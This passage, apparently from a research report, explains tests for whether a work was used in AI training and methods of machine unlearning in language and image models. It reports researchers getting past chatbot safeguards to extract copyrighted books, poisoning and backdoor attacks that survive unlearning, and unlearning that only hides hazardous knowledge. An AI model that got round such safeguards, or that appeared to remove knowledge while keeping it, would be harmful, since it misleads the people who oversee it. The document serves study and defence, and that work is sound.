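The results also depended on the kind of document. With a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange but only 5.5% of scientific papers. The rate for papers rose to 41% with four copies and about 79% with eight, though each of these figures is based on only about 100 pairs. Famous works tend to be repeated more often, so they are easier to detect, just as they are more likely to be memorised.

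### Whether anyone can know the false-positive rate

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that even better tests could not prove that a developer used a work. A judge needs to know the test's false-positive rate, which is how often it would give a positive result when the developer had not used the work. The accuser has to reject the null hypothesis that the developer trained the same model without it. Measuring the false-positive rate directly would require retraining the model without the work many times and counting the positive results. An outsider has neither the training data nor the developer's methods, and could not afford the computation.

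Testers use substitutes for this experiment, and Zhang and colleagues reject each of them:

- **Documents published after the cutoff** differ from earlier ones in date and topic.
- **Documents from just before and just after the cutoff** are more alike, but cover only a few weeks of anyone's work. The developer may also have last visited that source a year earlier, in which case it used none of them.
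- **Unpublished drafts** resemble the published work, but publication changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random and nearly chose Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia and no novels would still find the published text more familiar than the Osborne version, because so many other pages mention Harry Potter.

Rezaei and Liu (2022) warn in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* that a developer could discredit evidence from membership inference tests in court, because the tests often flag data that only resembles a training example. If a model trained on one photo, a test might also flag an unpublished photo that the photographer took a second earlier.

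Several researchers have since tried to control the error rate without retraining. Even and colleagues first train a classifier to estimate the probability π that a document belongs to the training group, based on its content. They then give each unused document a weight of π/(1 − π), so one with a π of 0.75 counts three times. In the White House experiment, this lowered the inflated AUC to about 0.6, in line with the fair comparison. The method needs some unused documents that resemble the used ones, and it estimates an average over many documents, so it can't show whether a developer used the photographer's portrait.

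*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) compares a suspected passage with N similar passages known to be absent from the training data. If m of these score at least as high as the suspected passage, its p-value is (1 + m)/(N + 1). With 99 comparison passages, a suspected passage that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 1%. This p-value is valid only if the suspected passage, had it not been used in training, could be treated as another draw from the comparison group. An accuser who can't see the training data has to argue that this condition holds.

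Other methods limit the share of flagged works that are flagged by mistake. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, add such a limit to existing tests, and *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) has a similar aim. But a strict limit may leave very few works flagged. When Banaei and colleagues set the limit at 5%, their basic score identified no used documents. The refined score identified about 54 of 4,832 in a pool where half the documents had been used, and almost none where 5% had been used.

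The OLMo experiment shows that someone can build the missing comparison when a developer publishes everything. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion still holds for a closed model and a single photograph. They accept two kinds of planted mark and the extraction of long passages as sound evidence, but not dataset inference, which tests a whole collection at once.

| Evidence | Null hypothesis | What the accuser needs |
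|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | The developer did not use the collection, so its works score like comparable unused works | The model's losses, and comparable works known to be unused |
| Planted marks | The model never trained on the mark, so it scores like the marks that chance might have picked instead | A random choice made before publication, and the model's losses, parameters or outputs, depending on the mark |
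| Extraction | The model never trained on the passage and produced it by prediction or by copying the prompt | The model's output, or its token probabilities for a more sensitive test |

### Testing a whole collection

Combining many examples makes a weak signal easier to detect. With the twin as a reference, Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at a 5% false-positive rate. They needed 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 with a more realistic reference, the version of OLMo released before the last training stage.

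These numbers depend on a fair comparison group. Training on some scientific papers also made the model better at predicting others, and this gain was larger than the extra gain from training on a particular paper. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 unused papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers would not correct this kind of error.

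Even works by one person may not be similar enough for dataset inference to be reliable. In an experiment in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), researchers randomly split a single author's blog posts on related topics and trained a model on one part. Dataset inference still indicated that the model had trained on posts it had never seen. The paper proposes generating artificial text for the comparison, but the result then depends on how well that text matches the real posts.

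The photographer has an archive of unpublished frames, but he chose the better frames to publish, so the two groups differ before any model trains on them. For future concerts, he could choose two equally good frames, flip a coin to decide which to publish, and keep the other offline. This would copy the design of the OLMo experiment, though that experiment used text and its numbers may not apply to pictures. He would also need the model's losses. He can compute them if the developer has published the model's parameters, but usually can't if the developer offers only a website that returns pictures.

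### Marks planted before publication

Data owners can create a comparison group by adding random marks to their data before publishing it. Suppose a newspaper adds a random number to each article, chosen from 1,000 possibilities, and records the choice. After a model comes out, the newspaper measures the model's loss on all 1,000 numbers and ranks them. If the model never trained on the chosen number, the chance that this number has one of the ten lowest losses is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. In general, the false-positive rate for a place in the lowest k of N is at most k/N. The test doesn't require retraining the model.

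Zhang and colleagues set two conditions for this calculation. The publisher must choose the mark uniformly at random, and the choice must not affect anything else in the training data. A meaningless string hidden in a page's code probably meets the second condition, because readers won't see or quote it. But software that keeps only a page's visible text will discard the string before training.

A valid test can also miss data that was used in training. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues, in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), planted invented sequences in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. Existing tests could not detect sequences repeated 100 times, but sequences of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75. Developers routinely remove repeated text, which would remove many such traps, and few writers would want a meaningless sequence repeated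 1,000 times in their book.

*Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to mark images by slightly altering them so that their features shift in a secret random direction. A classifier trained on enough of these images develops parameters that partly align with that direction. If it was not trained on them, its parameters should be unrelated to the direction. In 512 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions lies within about 0.09 of zero 95% of the time, so a much larger value is strong evidence that the marked images were used. The researchers detected the mark with a p-value below 0.0001 when 1% of the training images carried it. They tested classifiers, not image generators, and 1% of LAION-5B would be more than 58 million images.

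Text watermarks use a secret key to favour certain words. A model trained on watermarked text tends to favour the same words, and Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected this when 5% of the training text was watermarked. The usual method steers a language model's choice of words as it writes, so to watermark its articles, a newspaper would have to let a model rewrite them.

Unlike the other tests, marks can show which copy of a picture the developer used, if the photographer puts one mark in the file on his website and a different one in the file he sends to the newspaper. That would help him prove that a crawler ignored his robots.txt file. But marks, like cloaks, come too late for pictures already online.

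### Extracting long passages

If a model writes out several pages of a novel from a short prompt, chance can't plausibly explain the match. The passage has to be long because language models are good at guessing short phrases. Researchers usually require at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompt also must not reveal the passage.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models with published parameters. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly, then moved ten characters along and repeated this. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is demanding for an exact match, since a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would complete the passage only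 about once in 200 attempts.

Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Passages that the model would reproduce with a probability of at least 50% covered 43% of the Harry Potter book. For most of the 200 books tested, coverage was less than 2% even with the threshold lowered to 0.1%. Coverage was 0.38% at a 1% threshold for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, who sued Meta over its training data. The novel was in Books3, a collection that Meta used for Llama, so extraction can find almost nothing even when the developer did use a work.

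The researchers also tested books published after Llama was trained. In the book they describe in most detail, no passage other than copyright notices and popular quotations had a probability as high as one in a quadrillion. Controls like this make the Harry Potter result convincing.

Commercial chatbots usually have safeguards against reciting books. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of them in August and September 2025, and had to get past the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1. In their best runs, they recovered these shares of the first Harry Potter novel, counting only long, nearly exact passages:

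| Model | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The settings differed between models, so the table doesn't rank them by how much they memorised. The researchers tried to extract 11 books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less of the book.

A higher-profile claim is less reliable. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes training three commercial models further on some of an author's books, then prompting them with plot summaries of other books. It reports that the outputs covered 85–90% of the words in some books. A. Feder Cooper, who worked on the three extraction studies above, disputes this figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026). The measure counts matches as short as five words and pools 100 outputs for every excerpt.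 The detailed summaries in the prompts may contain the book's own phrases, and the experiment lacked a control with books the models had not trained on. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real extraction. Cooper published the criticism after current and prospective plaintiffs asked about citing *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* in court.

A short match can be misleading evidence of training, because a model can sometimes predict text it was not trained on. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues had OLMo 2 32B continue Wikipedia passages for ten tokens. The model exactly reproduced 7.54% of the passages from its training data and 1.84% of comparable passages that were not in it. About a quarter of the matches on training passages could therefore be ordinary prediction.

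Extraction also doesn't reveal where the developer got the text. Phi 4, which Microsoft did not train on whole copyrighted books, could complete a few passages from one such book because those passages quoted the Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. If extraction fails, the developer may still have used the text. This limitation also affects tests run after a deletion.

### What developers have to disclose

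Some laws require developers to disclose some of what these tests are used to infer. Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians to describe their training data on their websites.

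| | AI Act summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | General-purpose models; those on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 | Generative AI systems released or substantially changed since January 2022 |
| Public datasets | Names the large ones | Describes the sources or owners of datasets in general terms |
| Scraped websites | Lists the top 10% of domains by amount of content, or fewer for small companies | No list of domains |
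| Copyright and personal data | Describes measures to respect opt-outs; says whether the developer used its own users' data | Says whether the datasets include copyrighted material or personal information |
| Enforcement | Fines by the AI Office | No penalty of its own |

The AI Act summary is more useful to the photographer. If it lists the newspaper's domain, he learns that the developer scraped the newspaper's site, but not whether it collected his portrait. If it names a public dataset such as LAION-5B, he can search that dataset's table for links to his pictures. But his own website is small and probably won't be among the top 10% of domains that the summary lists, so the developer may have scraped it even if it isn't listed.

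A disclosure can also make a statistical test more informative. If the newspaper's domain is on the list and the developer probably used half of the site's pictures, about 83% of the alarms from the picture agency's test would be correct, rather than 9%. But the listing alone doesn't show that the developer used half of the pictures, because developers discard much of what they scrape.

The violinist can't use either law to find out whether her own data was used in training. Under AB 2013, she can learn that a dataset contains personal information, but almost any large scrape of the web does. Under the GDPR, she can ask a developer whether it holds data about her, but the developer would have the same trouble finding her data as it would with an erasure request.

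## How machine unlearning works and what it leaves behind

Suppose a developer admits that it trained an image generator on the violinist's portrait and agrees to remove her portrait. It can delete the file in seconds. To remove the portrait's influence from the model, it can either retrain from the start on the remaining data or try machine unlearning, which aims to produce much the same model as retraining would, with far less computation.

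### The formal goal

The portrait is the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The developer wants the model it would have had if it had trained on the retain set alone. But there is no single such model. Training software starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on the same data end with different parameters. Researchers therefore compare the probabilities of different results. In the definition set out by Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, a method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if both of these lines hold for every set R of possible parameters:

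Pr[unlearned model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[retrained model in R] + δ

Pr[retrained model in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[unlearned model in R] + δ

Here "retrained" means trained from the start without the forget set. No result may be much more or less likely after unlearning than after retraining. The number ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small allowance for cases that break the limit.

Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is zero, and retraining produces a model in R 10% of the time. Unlearning must then produce one between 9.0% and 11.1% of the time. If ε is 5, anything from 0.07% to 99.4% satisfies the definition, so the guarantee is very weak. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (2024), which reports on a research competition, calls a method exact if ε and δ are both zero.

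The definition doesn't require the model to fail on the forget set. If a language model could have predicted the end of a deleted sentence without training on it, it should still be able to do so after unlearning. A model that does unusually badly on a deleted article differs from one retrained without it, and someone who notices the difference can infer that the article was once in the training data.

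Having parameters close to those of a retrained model is not enough either. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) explain this in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* with a simple linear model. If such a model has one parameter for each word, and one word occurs in a single article, the parameter for that word is zero unless the model trained on the article. An unlearning method might shrink that parameter from 3 to 0.001, which is very close to zero but still reveals that the article was in the training data.

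The definition may be too strict for some purposes. *System-Aware Unlearning Algorithms* (2025) points out that the definition protects against an attacker who knows all the remaining training data and can run the unlearning software on it. The paper proposes a weaker definition based on what the developer's system still holds after a deletion.

The violinist may also want something the formal definition does not cover. Triantafillou and colleagues use "untraining" for removing the influence of particular examples, and "unlearning" for removing everything the model learned about a concept or behaviour. The formal definition covers only untraining. If the violinist wants the generator to stop drawing her, it should be compared with a model trained without any picture of her.

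### Exact unlearning with SISA

A developer can make retraining cheaper if it prepares before the first training run. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to do this called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. With the settings they used in their main experiments, it works like this:

1. The developer divides the training data at random into 20 shards and puts each example in only one of them.
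2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the 20 models exchange no information.
3. It divides each shard into 50 slices. It trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves the parameters as a checkpoint, then trains on the first two slices and saves again, and continues until the model has trained on all 50.
4. To classify a new example, it runs all 20 models and takes a majority vote.

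When someone asks for a deletion, the developer finds the shard and slice that contain the example, deletes the example, and retrains that shard's model from the checkpoint saved just before that slice. The other 19 models were never trained on the example, so nobody has to work out how it changed the parameters.

To fulfill one request, the developer therefore retrains one model on a twentieth of the data. In the best case, the example is in the last slice and the developer repeats only the final step, which is about 510 times faster than retraining everything.

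The saving shrinks quickly when requests arrive together, a weakness that *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also notes. Suppose 50 people each ask for the removal of one item, and the items are scattered at random across 20 shards. The chance that a given shard contains none of them is 0.95^50, or about 7.7%, so the requests affect an average of 20 × (1 − 0.95^50), or about 18.5, shards.

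| Single-item requests handled together | Average number of the 20 shards to retrain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 8.0 |
| 50 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 19.9 |

The second row would apply to the violinist alone if all four copies of her portrait were in the training data as separate items. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while there are fewer than about three requests per shard.

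SISA's speed advantage over full retraining varied across three tasks. With eight unlearning requests on a dataset of shopping records, it was 4.63 times as fast. With 18 requests on pictures of house numbers, it was 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder task with 1,000 kinds of object, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast with 39 requests, and the share of pictures whose correct label was among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 points. Starting each model from one already trained on other data cut that drop to about two points, but SISA can't remove anything the starting model had already learned.

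The exact guarantee also requires that people choose what to delete without reference to the published model, as *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out. But someone may ask for a deletion because the model reproduced their picture. Such requests depend on how the first model turned out, so the remaining data is no longer a neutral selection. The paper proposes a different way of assigning data to shards so that a guarantee can cover these requests too.

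SISA suits large language models poorly, mainly because it would lower quality and raise running costs. Each of the 20 models would learn from only a twentieth of the text. Classifiers that pick one of ten labels can vote, but language models would have to combine their probabilities for every token, so the developer would have to run all 20 to generate each one. Storage is a smaller problem. Saving 50 checkpoints for each of the 20 models would take 140 terabytes, at 70 billion parameters per model and two bytes per parameter, which a large company could afford.

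Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that developers can't apply SISA to a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way, such as Meta's Llama 3 405B. Some successors to SISA, which Xue, Hu and colleagues (2025) survey in *Towards Reliable Forgetting*, retrain only small modules attached to a large shared model.

### Removal in one calculated step

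Approximate unlearning starts from the finished parameters and adjusts them. For simple models, Guo and colleagues can calculate the adjustment directly:

w⁻ = w* + H⁻¹Δ

- w* is the trained model's parameters, and w⁻ is the parameters after removal.
- Δ is the removed example's contribution to the slope of the loss at w*.
- H is the curvature of the loss on the remaining data, which determines how far the parameters must move to flatten a given slope.

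This is a Newton step, a standard way to find the lowest point of a curve. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its training data is the numbers 2, 4 and 9. Training sets w to the value with the smallest sum of squared distances to those numbers, which is their mean, 5. To remove the 9, the software calculates the slope of its squared distance at w = 5, which is 2 × (5 − 9) = −8. The curvature from the two remaining numbers is 2 + 2 = 4. The new parameter is 5 + (−8)/4 = 3, the mean of 2 and 4, and the software found it without going through the remaining data again.

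The step is exact here because the loss is a perfect parabola. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions, also has a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss, with a single lowest point once the developer adds a standard penalty on large parameters. But this loss is not a perfect parabola, so the step slightly misses the lowest point. Guo and colleagues prove an upper limit on the size of the miss, and that limit roughly halves when the dataset doubles.

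The direction of the error could still reveal something about the removed example. To hide it, Guo and colleagues add a random term to the loss before the original training, and the size of this noise determines ε and δ. Errors from successive removals add up, so the developer eventually has to retrain. In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld showed that an attacker can force this sooner with training examples designed to trigger a full retraining when removed, which makes deletion expensive for the developer.

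Guo and colleagues' proof does not apply to neural networks, because a neural network's loss has many valleys instead of one bowl. The calculation is also too large, because H has an entry for every pair of parameters. Stable Diffusion has 890 million parameters, so its H would have about 8 × 10^17 entries.

Researchers have extended the method within the convex case. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) studies regression models with about as many parameters as examples. When the model and the dataset both grow a hundredfold, the error falls by a factor of about 10 after one Newton step and about 1,000 after two. For neural networks, *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024) reports that guarantees exist only under idealised conditions or when the developer alters the training process. Most researchers instead test experimentally how close a method comes to the definition.

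### Methods for large models

**Gradient ascent** reverses the usual direction of training. Training lowers the loss on an example, so the developer raises it again on the forget set:

θ ← θ + η · ∇ℓ(θ; forget set)

Here θ stands for the parameters, ∇ℓ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is the step size. The steps don't retrace the original training, because they start from the finished parameters.

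The process also has no natural end, because a language model's loss on a passage is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that passage, and this grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The software keeps changing parameters that the rest of the model needs, until the model can no longer write properly. Developers can stop early, or add a second term that keeps the loss low on the retain set. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that most methods of this kind minimise a combination of a forget term and a retain term.

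**Negative preference optimisation** (NPO) makes the push weaker as it succeeds. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) derives it from a method that trains chatbots on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats the text in the forget set as the rejected answer and leaves out the preferred one. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) gives the loss in this form:

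L = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β)

The ratio r is the probability the current model gives the text divided by the probability the original model gave it, and the developer chooses β. Differentiating the loss shows that each step is 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times as strong as the same step of gradient ascent. With β = 1, this factor is 1 at the start, when the two models are the same. It drops to 0.18 when the text is ten times less likely than before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundred times less likely. As β approaches zero, the factor stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) notes.

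Xu and colleagues report that NPO balanced forgetting and general ability better than gradient ascent did in tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chatbot with seven billion parameters. Giving more weight to the retain set improved both at first, but beyond a certain point it made the forgetting worse.

**Representation misdirection** (RMU) works on the numbers that a model computes on its way to an answer. Each layer of a language model turns a text into a list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. RMU changes the parameters to minimise a loss with two parts:

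‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the activations at a chosen layer, h₀ is those activations in the original model, u is a fixed random direction, c sets its length, and α sets the balance between the two parts. The first part pushes the activations for forbidden text towards a meaningless vector, so later layers get little usable information from them. The second part keeps the activations for other text unchanged, but only for the kinds of text that the developer includes in the retain set.

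NPO and RMU can make a model much less likely to produce a text, but neither comes with a proof that the resulting model is close to one retrained without the forget set.

### What the benchmarks measure

To compare a method with retraining, researchers need a forget set whose effect they can isolate. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A researcher briefly trains an existing model on all of them, then tries to remove some of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the model's earlier training data can't have included facts about them. Making the reference model also takes little compute, since the researcher only repeats the short final training without the authors chosen for removal.

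The setup that makes TOFU convenient also makes it easier than the violinist's case. The model learns the invented facts at the very end of training and from one source, whereas it trains on a picture from the web during the main training, perhaps in several copies.

MUSE tests unlearning on news articles and Harry Potter books, using six criteria. These include whether the model still reproduces the text, whether it still answers questions about the content, whether a membership test can detect the deletion, and how the model performs after a series of deletion requests. MUSE tested eight methods on models with seven billion parameters. Most methods reduced the model's reproduction of the text and knowledge of its content to some extent, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. Many also damaged the model's general ability.

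The choice of criteria can change which method scores best. Xu and colleagues describe a comparison on TOFU in which RMU suppressed memorised text more strongly than SimNPO, a simplified relative of NPO, but reduced the model's general ability more and scored lower overall. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set, also suppressed the text strongly, but it departed so far from the reference model that its privacy score was poor. When the comparison left privacy out, GradDiff ranked higher.

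A developer that wants to show a low rate of recitation therefore has a reason to choose a method that suppresses recitation more than retraining without the data would, but a data subject who wants nobody to learn that her data was used in training has a reason to prefer a method that comes closer to retraining.

Some results are hard to interpret without a retrained model for comparison. Xu and colleagues describe a medical question-answering model with eight billion parameters. Researchers removed 100 items from its parameters and from an attached memory. A membership test then became less accurate, with its AUC falling from 0.637 to 0.552, but the model still answered 73% of the deleted questions correctly. That figure alone doesn't show whether the model worked out the answers from other medical knowledge, which the formal definition allows, or whether the deleted items left a residue.

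WMDP, a benchmark with a different aim, consists of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computers. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's biology and computer security questions while largely preserving its general knowledge. A more recent method, ReGLU, confines the changes to directions that matter little for the retain set. It lowered the average score on the two subjects to 35.1%, compared with 38.1% for an earlier method, and kept at least 95% of the model's general score. That is progress, but a developer can also lower these scores by making the knowledge hard to reach without removing it.

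### How deleted content comes back

One way to look for hidden knowledge is to train the unlearned model a little further and see what returns. If the new training data contains the deleted text, its return alone does not show that the model had retained it, because any model could have learned it from that data. Recovering deleted material that the new data does not contain, or relearning it much faster than a model that never had it, is evidence of hidden knowledge.

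Several experiments have found such recovery. Łucki and colleagues trained an RMU-treated model on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subjects and recovered most of the ability that RMU had seemed to remove. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes systematic attacks on models unlearned with WMDP. The researchers who ran them concluded that the methods mainly obscure knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does. Further training isn't always necessary. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) cites work in which a small amount of related text in the prompt was enough.

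A developer could cause this by accident, since companies routinely train their models further after release. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that an important cause is text with a sentence structure similar to that of the deleted text, even if it is about something else. Removing everything about the deleted subject from later training data might therefore not prevent recovery.

Compression can have the same effect. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each parameter with fewer digits, so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Suppose the compressed format allows only steps of 0.1, and unlearning has moved a parameter from 0.52 to 0.54. Both values round to 0.5, and the change disappears. Unlearning methods that protect general ability tend to make small changes, which rounding can erase. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested this on MUSE in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning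 via Quantization* (2024). Models unlearned with such methods retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after compression to four bits per parameter.

Rounding cannot bring back knowledge of the forget set in an exactly retrained model, because that model was never trained on it. The results fit Kowalczuk and colleagues' finding that deleting the parameters that seemed responsible for a memorised picture in Stable Diffusion left the picture recoverable through other inputs.

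Researchers have begun to train against recovery. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes one explanation for the problem, which is that NPO leaves the parameters in a narrow dip where a small nudge undoes the work. The proposed remedy looks for a wider one:

minimise over θ: [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + v) ] + λ · L_retain(θ)

For each set of parameters, the software finds the small change v that would do most to restore the deleted content, then adjusts the parameters so that even this change restores little. The number ρ limits the size of v, and λ weights the retain set. LAU, another method that Xu and colleagues review, does something similar with changes to the activations. A third, PISCES, finds and edits the internal features linked to a concept. In tests on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, it removed only slightly more of the targeted concept than the methods it was compared with,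 but it resisted relearning better.

These methods make the content harder to recover, which may be enough to stop a casual user. They don't prove that the content has been removed, because a model trained to withstand one kind of attack may still be vulnerable to another. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend testing models against attacks that weren't used in training.

An assistant can also reproduce deleted content that is stored outside the model's parameters. Many assistants now keep notes on earlier conversations or look up documents while they answer. Xu and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers planted invented secrets in 50 long chat histories and then deleted the original messages. In tests with Gemma 3 12B, the score for word-for-word leakage was 0.20 in the worse of two parts of the memory, because summaries of the messages had survived. Rewriting the summaries lowered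 the score to 0.11, and deleting everything derived from the messages lowered it to zero. If a user asked a company to delete a conversation, removing it from the chat log and the model would therefore not be enough.

Even successful unlearning can reveal what was deleted. In *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed that someone who can query a model before and after a deletion can compare the answers to infer which example the developer removed. This risk is greatest for models with published parameters, because people can keep the old version.

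### Poison that survives unlearning

Poisoned data gives researchers a clearer test of unlearning than ordinary data, because they know what effect to look for. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of a training set and then tried to remove the poison with eight unlearning methods. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used in the original training, which would be a lot for a large model. They used ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on 50,000 pictures in ten categories, and GPT-2 with 355 million parameters on film reviews.

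In one experiment, they added 1,250 poisoned pictures meant to make the classifier worse at everything. A successful method should have restored its accuracy to that of a model retrained without them:

| Treatment | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Retraining without the poison | 89.2% |
| Further training on the clean data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains a "student" copy to depart from the original on the forget set | 84.2% |
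| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining of the last layers only | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 10%, the same as guessing |

Further training on the clean data worked fairly well here, while three of the methods in the table made the poisoned model worse. But further training typically failed against targeted poison, which makes a model misclassify a few chosen pictures, even though general accuracy looked good. No method removed every kind of poison from both models.

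Pawelczyk and colleagues also devised a poison that does no noticeable harm. They added faint random noise to some training pictures and kept a record of it. A model trained on a noisy picture reacts slightly more strongly to changes in the direction of that noise. Perfect unlearning should remove this link, but it was still detectable in the image classifier after all eight methods, even though a standard membership test had suggested that most of them had worked. The test could therefore have reassured a person whose picture was in the forget set while the model still carried a trace of it.

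The researchers offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Poison moves the parameters further than ordinary examples do, so a short round of unlearning can't bring them all the way back. It also moves them in directions that clean data barely affects, so more training on clean data doesn't undo the shift. If these explanations are right, an ordinary portrait may be easier to remove than a poisoned one. The models were small, and neither was an image generator, so the results can't show how well a developer could remove Nightshade's effects.

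A developer that has collected poison will also rarely have a complete list of it. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, researchers manipulated 1% of a training set and found that retraining, the standard that other methods try to match, failed to remove the damage even when they had identified 80% of the manipulated examples, because the rest caused the same damage in the new model. One method, which weakens the parameters most closely linked to the known poison, removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poison. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on that method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. *MUBox* (2025), a benchmark, found that success still varies greatly with the type of attack.

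Deletion requests can be part of an attack. Di, Douglas and colleagues (2023) added poisoned examples to a training set, along with others that cancelled their effect. The model behaved normally until the second group was deleted at the attacker's request, so a developer that honours every request automatically would activate the poison.

### Deletion, removal and suppression

The word "unlearning" now covers several aims, and Bogen and colleagues argue that this leads lawmakers to expect too much of it. A developer can delete data from its files, remove the data's influence from a model, or stop the model from producing a certain output, but doing one of these does not accomplish the others.

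| Aim | What the developer does | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the data | Erases the file from its dataset | The file's influence on existing models |
| Remove its influence | Retrains without it, or uses a method close to retraining | Similar outputs that the model learned from other data |
| Suppress an output | Trains the model to avoid it, or filters what users see | The data and its influence |

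Removing data may not stop a model from producing related outputs. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but these included people's own photographs of Mickey Mouse, and the model can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse from what it learned from them. A chatbot might likewise produce a deleted phone number because it has learned the format of phone numbers, or infer someone's illness from details in the prompt and records of similar patients.

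To prevent such outputs by removing material, the developer would have to decide what else to remove. Removing every picture of a red and blue costume might stop a model from drawing Spider-Man, but it would also make the model worse at drawing many things nobody objected to.

To suppress data about the violinist, a developer would have to keep some of it, because a filter needs some record of her face to recognise it. Filters also can't distinguish an unlawful copy from a permitted parody, because copyright law has no formula for when two works are too similar. Bogen and colleagues group most of the methods that researchers call unlearning for large language models, including NPO and RMU, with suppression, because these methods don't guarantee that the data's influence is gone.

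Bogen and colleagues also argue that a developer accused of copying can't clear itself by retraining its model without the plaintiff's work and getting a similar picture, because the training data may still contain other copies or imitations of the work. A different picture wouldn't prove that the work was the cause either, since randomness makes even two models trained on the same data produce different pictures.

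### Where suppression may be enough

The difference between removing information and suppressing it matters less if the law requires only suppression. Bogen and colleagues themselves cite a 2019 judgment in which the Court of Justice of the European Union considered requests to remove links from Google's search results. Google had to hide the links in the EU versions of its search engine, but did not necessarily have to delete the information from its storage. The court wanted measures that would "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users in the EU from reaching the links through a search for the person's name.

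A developer could argue that a filter on the violinist's name does the same. Imperfect technology can meet the standard of "seriously discourage", and a regulator could check it by having testers try to extract the picture. The test would have to account for scale, because a filter that stops 99.9% of attempts still lets 1,000 through if users make a million.

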